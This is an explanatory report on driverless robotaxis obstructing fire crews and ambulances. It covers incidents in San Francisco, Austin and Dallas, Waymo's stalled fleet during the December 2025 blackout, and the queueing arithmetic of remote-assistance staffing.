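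A sensible fallback would probably still begin with a stop, but the car would choose the place more carefully, avoiding narrow gaps and the space behind a ladder truck. If a siren approached and the lane behind was empty, the car could back up. With people on foot close by, it should stay still until somebody confirmed a path. This fallback would have freed Engine 12 and protected most of the firefighters in those near misses. But the software would be choosing a new plan just after its confidence in the previous one had dropped, and a wrong choice could injure somebody. In June 2023, after two Cruise cars met head-on in the only open lane beside a fire engine and stopped, an officer suggested that the company program its cars to go round the block when they detected an emergency scene, as most drivers do. That remedy is simpler and would work for cars that detect the scene from the corner,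 but not for cars already inside it.

### How crews get a stopped car moving

At a state meeting in August 2023, the City & County of San Francisco presented slides, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), stating that a robotaxi blocking firefighters should respond to the department's direction "immediately." In practice, responders often have to try one method after another to move the car.

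Responders usually start by trying to wave the car out of the way. When this works, it takes seconds and goes unreported, so the public evidence mainly covers failures. Tandon and colleagues cite a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that some robotaxis now respond to police gestures. But responders in Austin told a city council committee in April 2026 that cars had disregarded officers directing traffic on several occasions, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

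If the car doesn't move, an officer can talk to the company's staff through the car's speakers by getting a window to open or pressing a support button inside. On Pine Street in April 2023, a crew pounded on a Cruise car's windows and heard a voice a couple of minutes after the car had stopped. Another crew waited several minutes for a window to roll down, and a battalion chief who knocked repeatedly on a Waymo got no answer. Connections may be faster now, but not reliably. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, citing a Wired story about a private meeting with federal regulators, reports that officials from Austin and San Francisco said it had taken up to three minutes to reach an operator.

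Operators also give responders a hotline number. In July 2023, a call to Cruise about a car in front of a parked ladder truck took five minutes. The crew had put a traffic cone on the bonnet to keep it from moving, and when Cruise's representative suggested removing the cone so that staff could move the car remotely, the officer refused. At the Sacramento Street fire, it took 8 to 10 minutes after contact with the company before the car backed out, with a fire officer holding up traffic for it. (During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, one caller waited 53 minutes.)

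The person who answers can try to reposition the car remotely, usually by suggesting a path. In June 2023 a Waymo stopped across the doors of a San Francisco fire station just as Engine 2 had to leave for a patient with breathing trouble. The officer got into the car and spoke to a flustered employee, who needed more than two minutes to get it moving. In April 2023, on Roanoke Street, a Waymo operator told a truck officer that he understood, but the car did not move, and the truck had to reverse out and find another street. Waymo staff told other crews that they could not back a car up remotely.

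A fast answer from remote staff can still be wrong. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) describes a preliminary finding by accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 because a remote agent had wrongly told the car it could pass.

If guidance fails, the operator can release the car to manual control, which disengages the automated driving system and lets someone in the driver's seat drive it like any other car. San Francisco crews couldn't count on this in early 2023. In April, firefighters who had woken a sleeping passenger offered to move his Waymo out of a narrow street, but a company representative refused them access. On June 7, it took over eight minutes to get another Waymo into manual mode outside the station that Engine 2 had struggled to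 leave two days earlier, and the engine crew could not respond to their medical call. But on August 5, a crew at a car fire put a Waymo into manual mode and moved it themselves before company staff arrived.

When remote help fails, an officer can get in and drive a stopped car out of the way only if it has a steering wheel. Zoox's car has none, and Tesla designed its Cybercab without a wheel or pedals. The Cybercab presents "new tactical challenges" for Austin's emergency crews, who recently completed training on it (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*).

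The last resort is to send a field team or a tow truck. In the incident with the cone, Cruise's employee arrived after only about seven minutes. Another Cruise car, which had driven over a hose at a vehicle fire, blocked a side street for about 45 minutes until a technician came. In June 2023 a Cruise car boxed in a fire engine beside the company's parking lot, and the technicians there said somebody from the main campus had to move the car. More than ten minutes later nobody had arrived, but another truck made room and the engine got out.

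Traffic can make removing a stopped car take much longer. On July 4, 2026, robotaxis stalled among the crowds at San Francisco's waterfront fireworks, and tow trucks got stuck in the same congestion. Some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

The delays add up when one method after another fails. An officer who waves at a car for 30 seconds, waits two minutes for a remote worker to answer, gives that worker a minute to try to move the car, and needs another minute to take over the driving has spent four and a half minutes on one car. The San Francisco figures are mostly crews' own estimates from 2023, and Waymo has since improved the handover. Even so, the two best-documented cases of 2026 each took about three minutes.

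### The ambulance on Harrison Street, August 2023

On the night of August 14, 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets in San Francisco. Harrison has four one-way lanes there. A fire crew had parked its engine across the two left lanes to shield the patient, and a police car was also on that side. Two Cruise cars had stopped in the two right lanes.

The ambulance crew described what followed in two reports. The patient had the lowest possible score for consciousness, was barely breathing and had no pulse in the limbs. Police tried and failed to take manual control of the Cruise cars. Once the patient was loaded, the crew had to find a police officer and ask him to move his car so they could leave. The patient died in hospital 20 to 30 minutes after arriving. In the first report, the crew concluded that the delay, "no matter how minimal", contributed to a poor outcome.

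Cruise denied this, telling Popular Science (*Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*) that the ambulance had a clear path past its car and that other vehicles, including another ambulance, had used it. The company also said that the ambulance left as soon as the patient was aboard. But footage provided to The New York Times shows the ambulance going around a Cruise car about 90 seconds after the crew loaded the patient.

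The footage doesn't settle the dispute. Ninety seconds is longer than "immediately", but an ambulance crew may have work to do in the back before driving off, so the robotaxis may account for all of that time or only a little of it. The two accounts could also describe different moments, if the path opened only after the police car moved. A note in the department's file shows that on August 16 staff were still trying to find out how long the cars had been there and how long they had delayed the ambulance, so the crew had blamed the delay before anyone had measured it.

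The injuries were so severe that the public evidence can't show whether a delay of about a minute changed the outcome, but it shows that the crew had to arrange a way out when they should have been leaving. Responders had themselves blocked part of the street with a police car, but an officer could move it when the crew asked.

### The Austin shooting, March 2026

Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire at Buford's, a bar in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo was on its way to pick up a passenger nearby. According to the company's statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the car came to a blocked road and began a U-turn. An ambulance appeared when the car was halfway through the turn, and the car "briefly yielded" until an officer helped.

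A bystander's video shows the Waymo sideways across the street, inching forward while the ambulance waits with its lights on. KSAT reports that the ambulance driver had to find another route. An officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speakers. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat, then nearly a minute, in communication with Waymo, to disengage the system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

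Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* reports that Austin's ambulance service confirmed the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access and said the officer had followed established protocol. The service's chief, Robert Luckritz, said that responders arrived within 57 seconds, that more than 20 units responded, and that "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes."

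He is probably right, and he had no obvious reason to play the incident down, since he also said he had raised concerns with Waymo. But the 57-second figure is for the first responders to arrive, not the ambulance behind the robotaxi. The number of units is the better explanation, because others could treat the wounded while one ambulance took a detour. A patient in cardiac arrest at home may have only one ambulance coming. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self-driving cars in emergencies*, John Nohinek, a lawyer who follows autonomous vehicle cases, similarly called the city "very lucky" and asked what would happen next time.

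Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo gave officials a confidential account of the incident and promised to improve its emergency procedures, but did not attend the council committee's meeting in April.

### The Dallas explosion, May 2026

At the end of May, a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas killed three people. More than 100 firefighters responded at the peak. Jonathan Banda, a Dallas County deputy constable, found an empty Waymo sideways in a street near the fire.

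KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo self-driving* (2026) describes the next three and a half minutes, which Banda's body camera recorded. He told the car several times to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel. When an assistant came on the speaker, Banda said there was a fire round the corner and the car had to move. The assistant asked for a second, and more than 30 seconds later said the system seemed to have an issue. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the assistant said he needed Banda's agency and badge number first. Banda replied, "Come on, man," and soon afterwards drove the car out of the street.

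Waymo says the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area, as other drivers were doing, and had paused to let traffic pass when the officer walked up. It also says the street "remained clear" and other vehicles got by. In FOX 4's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, Banda says he could hear sirens. He says another engine was coming down the street with hoses the crews needed just as the company released the car to him.

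These accounts are compatible, because a gap wide enough for cars may be too narrow for a fire engine, and FOX 4 itself describes the route as partially blocked. Neither outlet reports that an engine had to stop and wait. The documented effect is that an officer lost three and a half minutes at a five-alarm fire, and the engine's arrival suggests there was little time to spare.

Asking for identification has a reasonable purpose, because a company shouldn't hand its car to anyone who claims to be a police officer. But Banda was a uniformed officer standing beside a vehicle with cameras on every side, so Waymo could have released the car based on what its staff could see and taken the badge number afterwards.

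By Waymo's accounts, both cars stopped partway through turning round because they were yielding to someone. A car sideways across a street blocks nearly five metres of it, the car's length, instead of its width of about two, so this is the worst point in the turn to stop and yield. A Cruise car similarly stalled across 26th Street during a three-point turn at a fire in August 2023. A planner could check before starting a turn whether it can finish, and complete the turn or back out when a siren approaches. This seems a much easier problem than interpreting a stranger's gestures, although a car that keeps going to finish its turn could hit somebody who steps into the gap.

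### Training, or free roadside assistance

Waymo's main answer to these incidents is to train responders. At a San Francisco hearing on March 2, 2026, the day after the Austin shooting, a Waymo representative said the company had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders through an online programme. KSAT reports that police and firefighters in San Antonio have received training and a quick-reference guide. In Dallas, city spokespeople said in March, less than three months before the explosion, that emergency officials were still working out their protocols.

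Training probably helps. The Austin officer knew that he could drive the car, and moved it off the street within two minutes of reaching the scene. But he still needed Waymo to disengage the system, and training responders cannot shorten the wait for a remote worker. Jalopnik's writer, who has trained as a first responder, found that a slideshow of Waymo's training material explains the car reasonably well but offers little help with an unresponsive one beyond a phone number.

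Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, objected at the hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, which draws on SFGATE's reporting. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, told Waymo that he mostly heard an offer to train responders better for a job the company should be doing. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society argues that responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles.

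Waymo replied that responders had asked for the ability to drive its cars, and that it wanted to limit its use as much as possible. The fire department's files support the first claim. After Waymo refused in 2023 to let firefighters move the car with the sleeping passenger, one officer in the chain of command called it very concerning that crews couldn't take over these cars.

Asking for manual control was sensible in Austin and Dallas, because an officer was already beside the car and no field team could have reached it within three minutes. The complaint is much stronger when the company turns to public services because its own methods have failed. In August 2025 a grass fire closed Interstate 280 south of San Francisco, and Highway Patrol officers led traffic the wrong way back to an exit. One of the cars was a Waymo with one passenger, and an officer had to take it over, according to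 The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). The local fire district had attended a training with Waymo.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* adds that remote staff had failed to get the car moving, and that a Waymo employee wanted officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger. TechCrunch found at least six emergencies in which responders had to take control of a Waymo, although the company has its own roadside team. That is a small number for a fleet of thousands, but it includes only the cases that reporters could find. The few minutes an officer spends moving a robotaxi matter little to a city on a quiet night, but much more when a wildfire has closed the highway.

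## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic signals went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets across the affected area. Emergency crews who were used to dealing with one stuck robotaxi at a time had to deal with many at once.

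Most of what is known about that day comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, where a judge had asked the companies and the city what happened. Waymo replied on January 30, 2026. Two weeks later, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

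### Noon to 5:55 p.m.

Waymo says the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, but Smart Cities Dive reports that PG&E recorded a significant outage starting at 1:09 p.m., which peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in these first hours and kept carrying passengers.

The city's records show that some Waymos were in the way more than two hours before the surge that the company describes. At 2:18 p.m. dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation. The first crew arrived two minutes later and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic to make room for the units behind them. At about 2:30 p.m. somebody called 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a Waymo stopped at a dark signal at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard, according to a news story that Lightsource reposted. Mary Ellen Carroll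 of the Department of Emergency Management later said that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", as The Voice of San Francisco reports. These are only a few early cases among hundreds of cars, so they don't disprove Waymo's account.

At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to its depot because its facilities had lost power. Around the same time, dispatchers started calling the company's hotline for first responders. But Waymo kept taking passengers. At 4 p.m. its press office told the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars were still serving the city, according to *CA* (2026), Mass Transit's reprint of the Chronicle's reporting.

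At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending remote staff far more requests for confirmation than usual, and replies slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo blames the scale of the outage and its software's caution, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because the number of customers without power had peaked two hours earlier. The sun set just before 5 p.m. Darkness and evening traffic on the last weekend before Christmas may have made the intersections harder for the software to judge, though this is only a guess.

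At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and Seventh streets, but a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and called again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say in the filing what was wrong with the patient or whether another crew got there first, so the harm from this delay is unknown.

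At 5:32 p.m. dispatchers sent firefighters to a working fire near Saint Louis Alley and Grant Avenue, in Chinatown, and sent robotaxi companies an *avoid-the-area message*, a notice to keep their cars out of a marked area. The first crew arrived at 5:36, and the dispatchers sent another message a minute later. But a Waymo was blocking all of Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street, and another fire unit could not get past. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

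While the dispatcher waited, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

### After the suspension

Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the streets. The city received the most reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m., and dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 8. Cars already waiting at intersections still needed replies to their requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, says that the company told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to the depots in waves. The returning cars presumably had to cross more intersections with dark signals, and could have sent more requests. In a video from outside the depot at 14th and Folsom streets, the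 narrator describes "absolute mayhem" as Waymos sit in the road with their indicators blinking.

Mawakana answered the mayor's first texts about blocked streets with a thumbs-up emoji. At 8:24 p.m., after the two had spoken by phone, she wrote that all the locations were clear. She added that her staff had cleared them before 7 and should have told him, but that Waymo's teams were still finding new locations.

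Some of the stopped cars clustered together. Six Waymos blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation of city records. Fortune reports that Tyler Cervini, a Mission District resident, said five had crowded the intersection outside his apartment and his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

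The city's records also include seven incidents in which stopped Waymos blocked vehicles of Muni, the city's bus and rail system, delaying one by 41 minutes. Muni's controllers said they had heard about more cases, but staff were too busy keeping the service running to write them down.

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in the areas that still had no power.

### Why the cars waited

On December 20 Waymo's cars often got through dark intersections without help by treating them as all-way stops, where the first vehicle to arrive goes first. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If that figure is even roughly right, SiliconANGLE (2025) was wrong to conclude that the cars were "unable to deal with blank traffic lights".

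The trouble came when the software requested confirmation from remote staff and the car waited for the answer. Waymo says it introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo doesn't explain what the check protects against, but it could help prevent two kinds of crashes. A signal can look dark because of glare or because a truck is blocking part of it. If the software then treats the intersection as an all-way stop, the car may drive through a red light. At a wide intersection, drivers on the other street may also fail to notice that the signal is out and cross without stopping. When dark signals are rare, avoiding a serious crash is worth a few seconds of a person's time.

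In a blackout, the same check is much less useful and creates much more work. Hundreds of cars send nearly the same request within a few hours, and the answer is almost always yes. An agent who confirms that a signal is dark releases one car at one intersection, and that car may send another request a few blocks later. Waymo's 829 cars crossed an average of more than eight dark signals each, so one trip could produce several requests.

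William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and said the cars could have kept traffic moving if the company had let them proceed without the extra check by remote staff. That is probably true of most of the intersections, though nobody outside Waymo knows how often the staff told a car not to proceed.

### What the figures count

Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars, about a third of the more than 2,500 it had nationwide, spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In those 11 hours the fleet had 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more.

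Many accounts have counted each of these stalls as a separate car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". Only 829 cars could have stalled. They averaged about two stalls each, and if some never stalled, the others did so more often.

According to Waymo, over 96 percent of the stoppage events ended with the car driving on by itself, but this figure doesn't show how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked an intersection for half an hour before receiving an answer and driving on would count towards the 96 percent, and presumably also towards the 7,000 dark signals that Waymo says its cars "successfully traversed". By definition, each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the real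 total was certainly higher.

The remaining stops, just over 60, ended in manual retrieval. Waymo points out that some of these cars were parked out of traffic. It knows of two cars that first responders moved, but SFMTA found at least four incidents in which responders recorded moving one. The city thinks its own count is much too low because emergency crews put more urgent work ahead of reporting these incidents.

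SFMTA also identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. Most of the reports came through 311. About a fifth mentioned emergency services, and a quarter involved more than one car.

This does not show that there was seven times as much obstruction, because people stuck in a traffic jam have more reason to complain about a robotaxi than people who can drive round it. The 42 incidents are also very few compared with the 1,593 stoppage events, even allowing for reports that covered several cars. Either most of the stops bothered nobody much or most people who were bothered didn't call, and both are probably true to some extent.

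The hotline figures are more reliable because the city knows how long its own staff were on the phone. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo that took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. On the same day, the city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours instead of the usual 507. The large majority of the 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, but the dispatchers on hold with Waymo were also needed for those calls.

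These numbers don't separate the gridlock Waymo caused from the gridlock the blackout would have caused anyway. Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and repeats its objection that the count includes Waymos held up by other traffic. But that traffic may have been stuck behind another Waymo. SFMTA accepts that the two effects are hard to tell apart and argues that preparing for the next emergency matters more than exact attribution, which makes sense for a city that has to plan for earthquakes.

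To answer this, someone would have to know where, when and for how long each car stopped, then compare those intersections with dark ones that had no robotaxis. Operators report such details to the commission, but the city can't see them because Waymo claims confidentiality. At a conference on January 9, the company's lawyer refused to give even the total number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released the total three weeks later but said this did not waive its claim over other stoppage data.

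The judge had also asked whether there were passengers in the stopped cars. Waymo gave no number, but said it generally tells riders to stay seated with their belts fastened, although they may get out if they choose.

### Whether Waymo should have seen it coming

In its January filing, Waymo called the outage "a novel challenge" for its fleet and said that its cars had handled the vast majority of situations. It also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address in its review. The outage was unusual. City officials had advised people to stay at home, and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic, which made it harder to decide whether to suspend the service.

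Philip Koopman thinks the problem was an "operational management failure", not a software failure, because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes his view that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to advise the federal safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure.

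San Francisco also considers the event foreseeable, and asked the state to make operators write and test disaster plans. The city had already seen part of the problem on June 8, 2025, during another activation of its emergency operations centre. Dispatchers sent several avoid-the-area messages and then called Waymo's hotline five times. They spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

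The city and Koopman have the better case. Waymo says it had designed the confirmation checks for a much smaller service and had already used them in smaller outages. It could hardly have predicted the date or size of the blackout, but more cars crossing more dark signals would obviously send more requests. The company also had reason to know by June that city dispatchers couldn't always get through on its hotline.

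Koopman's distinction between management and software is less convincing. Waymo did have too few people to answer the cars' requests, but the software let a car sit in the road until someone answered. An engineer could have programmed it to do something better after a minute or two, such as cross when the intersection was clear or look for a place to pull over. Waymo responded by changing both the software and the staffing.

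Other companies' experience is little help in judging how avoidable the failure was. Elon Musk posted that "Tesla robotaxis were unaffected by the SF power outage", but SiliconANGLE points out that those cars had human drivers. A driver can take a car through a dark intersection whether or not its software can interpret the signal, so the post doesn't show how a driverless Tesla would have coped.

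Zoox would be a fairer comparison because its cars carry no driver, but little is publicly known about how its much smaller San Francisco service performed during the blackout. The judge asked whether other companies had suffered similar stoppages, and Waymo did not answer in its filing. SFMTA's count of 42 incidents covers autonomous vehicles from any company, though Waymo is the only one it names in its account of the day.

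### The hearing of March 2026

On March 2, 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors that the company took "full responsibility" for the communication gaps. Asked about first responders' trouble in reaching Waymo, he said that "absolutely we did not perform well in that regard", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

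Cooper also said Waymo had not suspended the service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, not to cancel trips in progress immediately. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, since leaving passengers at the roadside in a blackout could put them at risk. But it doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new passengers after 3 p.m., when it was already recalling cars because its own buildings had lost power. Most city rides last well under an hour, so if Waymo had stopped taking bookings then, most of its cars would have been empty by the time the requests surged, and it could have parked them.

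Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the committee that a Waymo had entered an avoid-the-area zone and was encroaching on a scene where his crews were already working. He said a firefighter had to leave the scene to deal with it.

The supervisors learned that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on people in the Philippines in a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, answered that their location had made no difference on December 20. He may well be right, because the cars were waiting for an assistant to become available, and assistants in Arizona can also answer only one request at a time.

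Waymo's representatives would not say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have enough staff for the next emergency. Cooper had no figure for how many extra people Waymo had hired to handle surges. The fire and emergency management departments asked Waymo to feed their messages about areas to avoid directly into its software, but Cooper would not commit to that. The committee had no power to insist, because the state regulates robotaxis. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the committee voted to file the hearing and took no other action.

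### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes that directly address the cause of the jam. It set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It also built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Jain told the committee that cars that receive this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

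The alert alone would have gained Waymo less than an hour. According to the company, requests began to rise sharply only at about 5 p.m., and it suspended the service at 5:55. An earlier warning would have had to come from another source, such as PG&E or the dark traffic signals that the cars had been detecting since noon.

Marking the region should help more, because it changes how much the software can rely on its cameras. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one signal in 10,000 is dark on a normal day and that the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. Of 10,000 signals, it will report about 11 as dark, but only one of those will be dark, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a blackout where nine signals in ten are dark, the software will correctly report 9,000 as dark and get only about one of the working signals wrong. Asking a person about each signal it reports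 as dark would almost never change the answer.

The change also creates a new risk, because power comes back one area at a time. By the morning after the fire, PG&E had restored it to about three-quarters of the affected customers, according to SiliconANGLE, while other parts of the city were still dark. If Waymo leaves a region marked for too long, a car may too readily classify a working signal as dark and drive through a red light hidden by glare or a truck. The company has to keep the marking up to date, and should probably make the software check more carefully for any sign of a lit signal. The marking also doesn't help the cars deal with drivers who ignore the all-way stop.

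Waymo said it had made other changes for the people who have to deal with its cars, including more training for emergency hotline staff, a system for deciding which problems to handle first, and a line of communication that stays open during large events. Mahmood was not reassured, and compared the 50-minute wait in December with a state law that would soon require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

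Neither Waymo nor the city appears to have published an account of how the updated cars behaved in a blackout of similar size. According to GSMinfo, the mayor's office now thinks that robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones, and the city uses geofences, boundaries drawn on the cars' maps, to keep them away from large events.

Waymo has become quicker to suspend rides. On November 23, 2026, Waymo and Mayor Lurie announced that the company would pause rides in the Bay Area that day because forecasters expected storms over Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Cars that are already off the road can't block streets if traffic signals fail. But the more often Waymo pauses before bad weather, the longer it may take to find out whether its cars can now get through a blackout without requesting help.

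## Why remote help runs short when many cars ask at once

During the December blackout, Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals because its remote staff could not answer their requests fast enough. Call centres have the same problem when too many customers ring at once, and the mathematics telephone engineers developed for this problem applies fairly directly to robotaxis.

### The arithmetic of the queue

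Three numbers determine whether a queue forms: the *arrival rate* λ, which is how many requests come in each minute, the *handling time* s, which is how many minutes a person spends on each, and the number of staff on duty, N. The arrival rate multiplied by the handling time gives the load, A, which is the average number of people needed at any moment. The system saturates when

λ × s > N

Suppose 600 cars are driving through a blackout, each sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving, and 40 people are on duty to respond. These numbers are invented. The cars send about 30 requests a minute. If each request takes one minute to handle, about 30 of the 40 people are busy at any time and there is almost no queue.

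If each request takes two minutes, perhaps because the intersection is dark and crowded, the load rises to about 60 people. The 40 on duty can clear only 20 requests a minute. At that pace it takes 600 / 20 = 30 minutes to give every car one answer. A car drives for 20 of those minutes, so it stands still for the rest:

600 / 20 − 20 = 10 minutes

The car waits about eight minutes for a person and two more while that person handles the request. At any moment, 20 × 10 = 200 cars are standing still, a third of the fleet. The handling time has only doubled, but each stop has grown from one minute to ten. More than 100 cars are stationary within the first 15 minutes.

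The queue levels off at about 200 because a stopped car sends no new requests. In an ordinary call centre, a saturated queue keeps growing as long as customers keep calling. The staff's workload is limited here only because so many cars are blocking the streets.

If each car sends only one request an hour, answering them takes about 20 people and the queue disappears, even at two minutes per request. This is why it helps to tell cars about an outage, as Waymo can now do by marking a region as blacked out.

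### Staffing for requests that arrive independently

On a normal day one car meets a double-parked truck and another, across town, a closed lane. Neither event makes the other more likely, so busy and quiet moments largely cancel out across the fleet. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing, gives the chance that a new request has to wait:

P = X / (S + X), where X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

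and S is the sum of A^i / i! for every i from 0 to N − 1. With a load of 30 and a staff of 40, about one request in 18 has to wait, on average for six seconds if each takes a minute to handle. The formula applies only while N is larger than A.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, used the formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) reports that 19,072 people working in shifts would be enough if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency made them all need a remote driver at once, Boston alone would need nearly eight times the staff estimated for the entire country.

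His figure of 397 hours comes from how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and it probably greatly overstates the time between requests for help. Hubbard's count of about one remote assistance stop per 200 miles works out to one every 14 hours, if a car averages 15 miles an hour. A realistic national staff would therefore be larger, but its size would still rest on the assumption that cars get into trouble independently, which fails in Boston.

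Large fleets may be more exposed than small ones to a surge in requests. Random swings in demand grow only with the square root of the load, so a fleet that keeps 30 remote staff busy on average needs about 10 spare people, while one that keeps 3,000 busy needs only about 100 for a similar chance of a prompt answer. Spare capacity falls from a third of the load to about 3 percent. The smaller margin is efficient on a normal day, but a 4 percent rise in requests is enough to saturate the larger fleet's staff.

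A blackout can raise requests by far more than that. During the December blackout, the average Waymo crossed about eight dark signals in six hours. If it had requested help at each one, its request rate would have been about 20 times the rate of one every 14 hours.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a support centre when requests come in batches. They mainly considered batches from a single uncertain car, which sends out simulations of several possible futures, each to a different person for advice, but they also mention disasters as a source of large batches. The effect on staffing is similar whether a batch comes from one car or a hundred. If requests arrive 100 at a time instead of singly, the average load can stay the same while its typical swings become seven to ten times larger, so a staff sized for single requests will often be overwhelmed.

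### What the companies told Senator Markey

To apply this arithmetic to a real fleet, an outsider needs to know how many people are on duty, how often the cars send requests and how long each request takes. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies 14 questions that covered roughly these figures. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), states that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

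Waymo's letter to the senator disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide, half of them in the Philippines. Waymo withheld its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but the fleet size given in the same letter implies about 43 cars for each person on duty. May Mobility said only that it employed "a relatively small number" of remote assistants.

The companies were more open about where their staff work, and most gave the delay on the connection between car and person, in thousandths of a second (ms):

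| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for those abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Several centres in the United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back |
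| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers both these delays and Waymo's use of overseas staff with Philippine rather than US driving licences serious risks. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard specifies what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo replied that delay matters much less for remote assistance than for remote driving.

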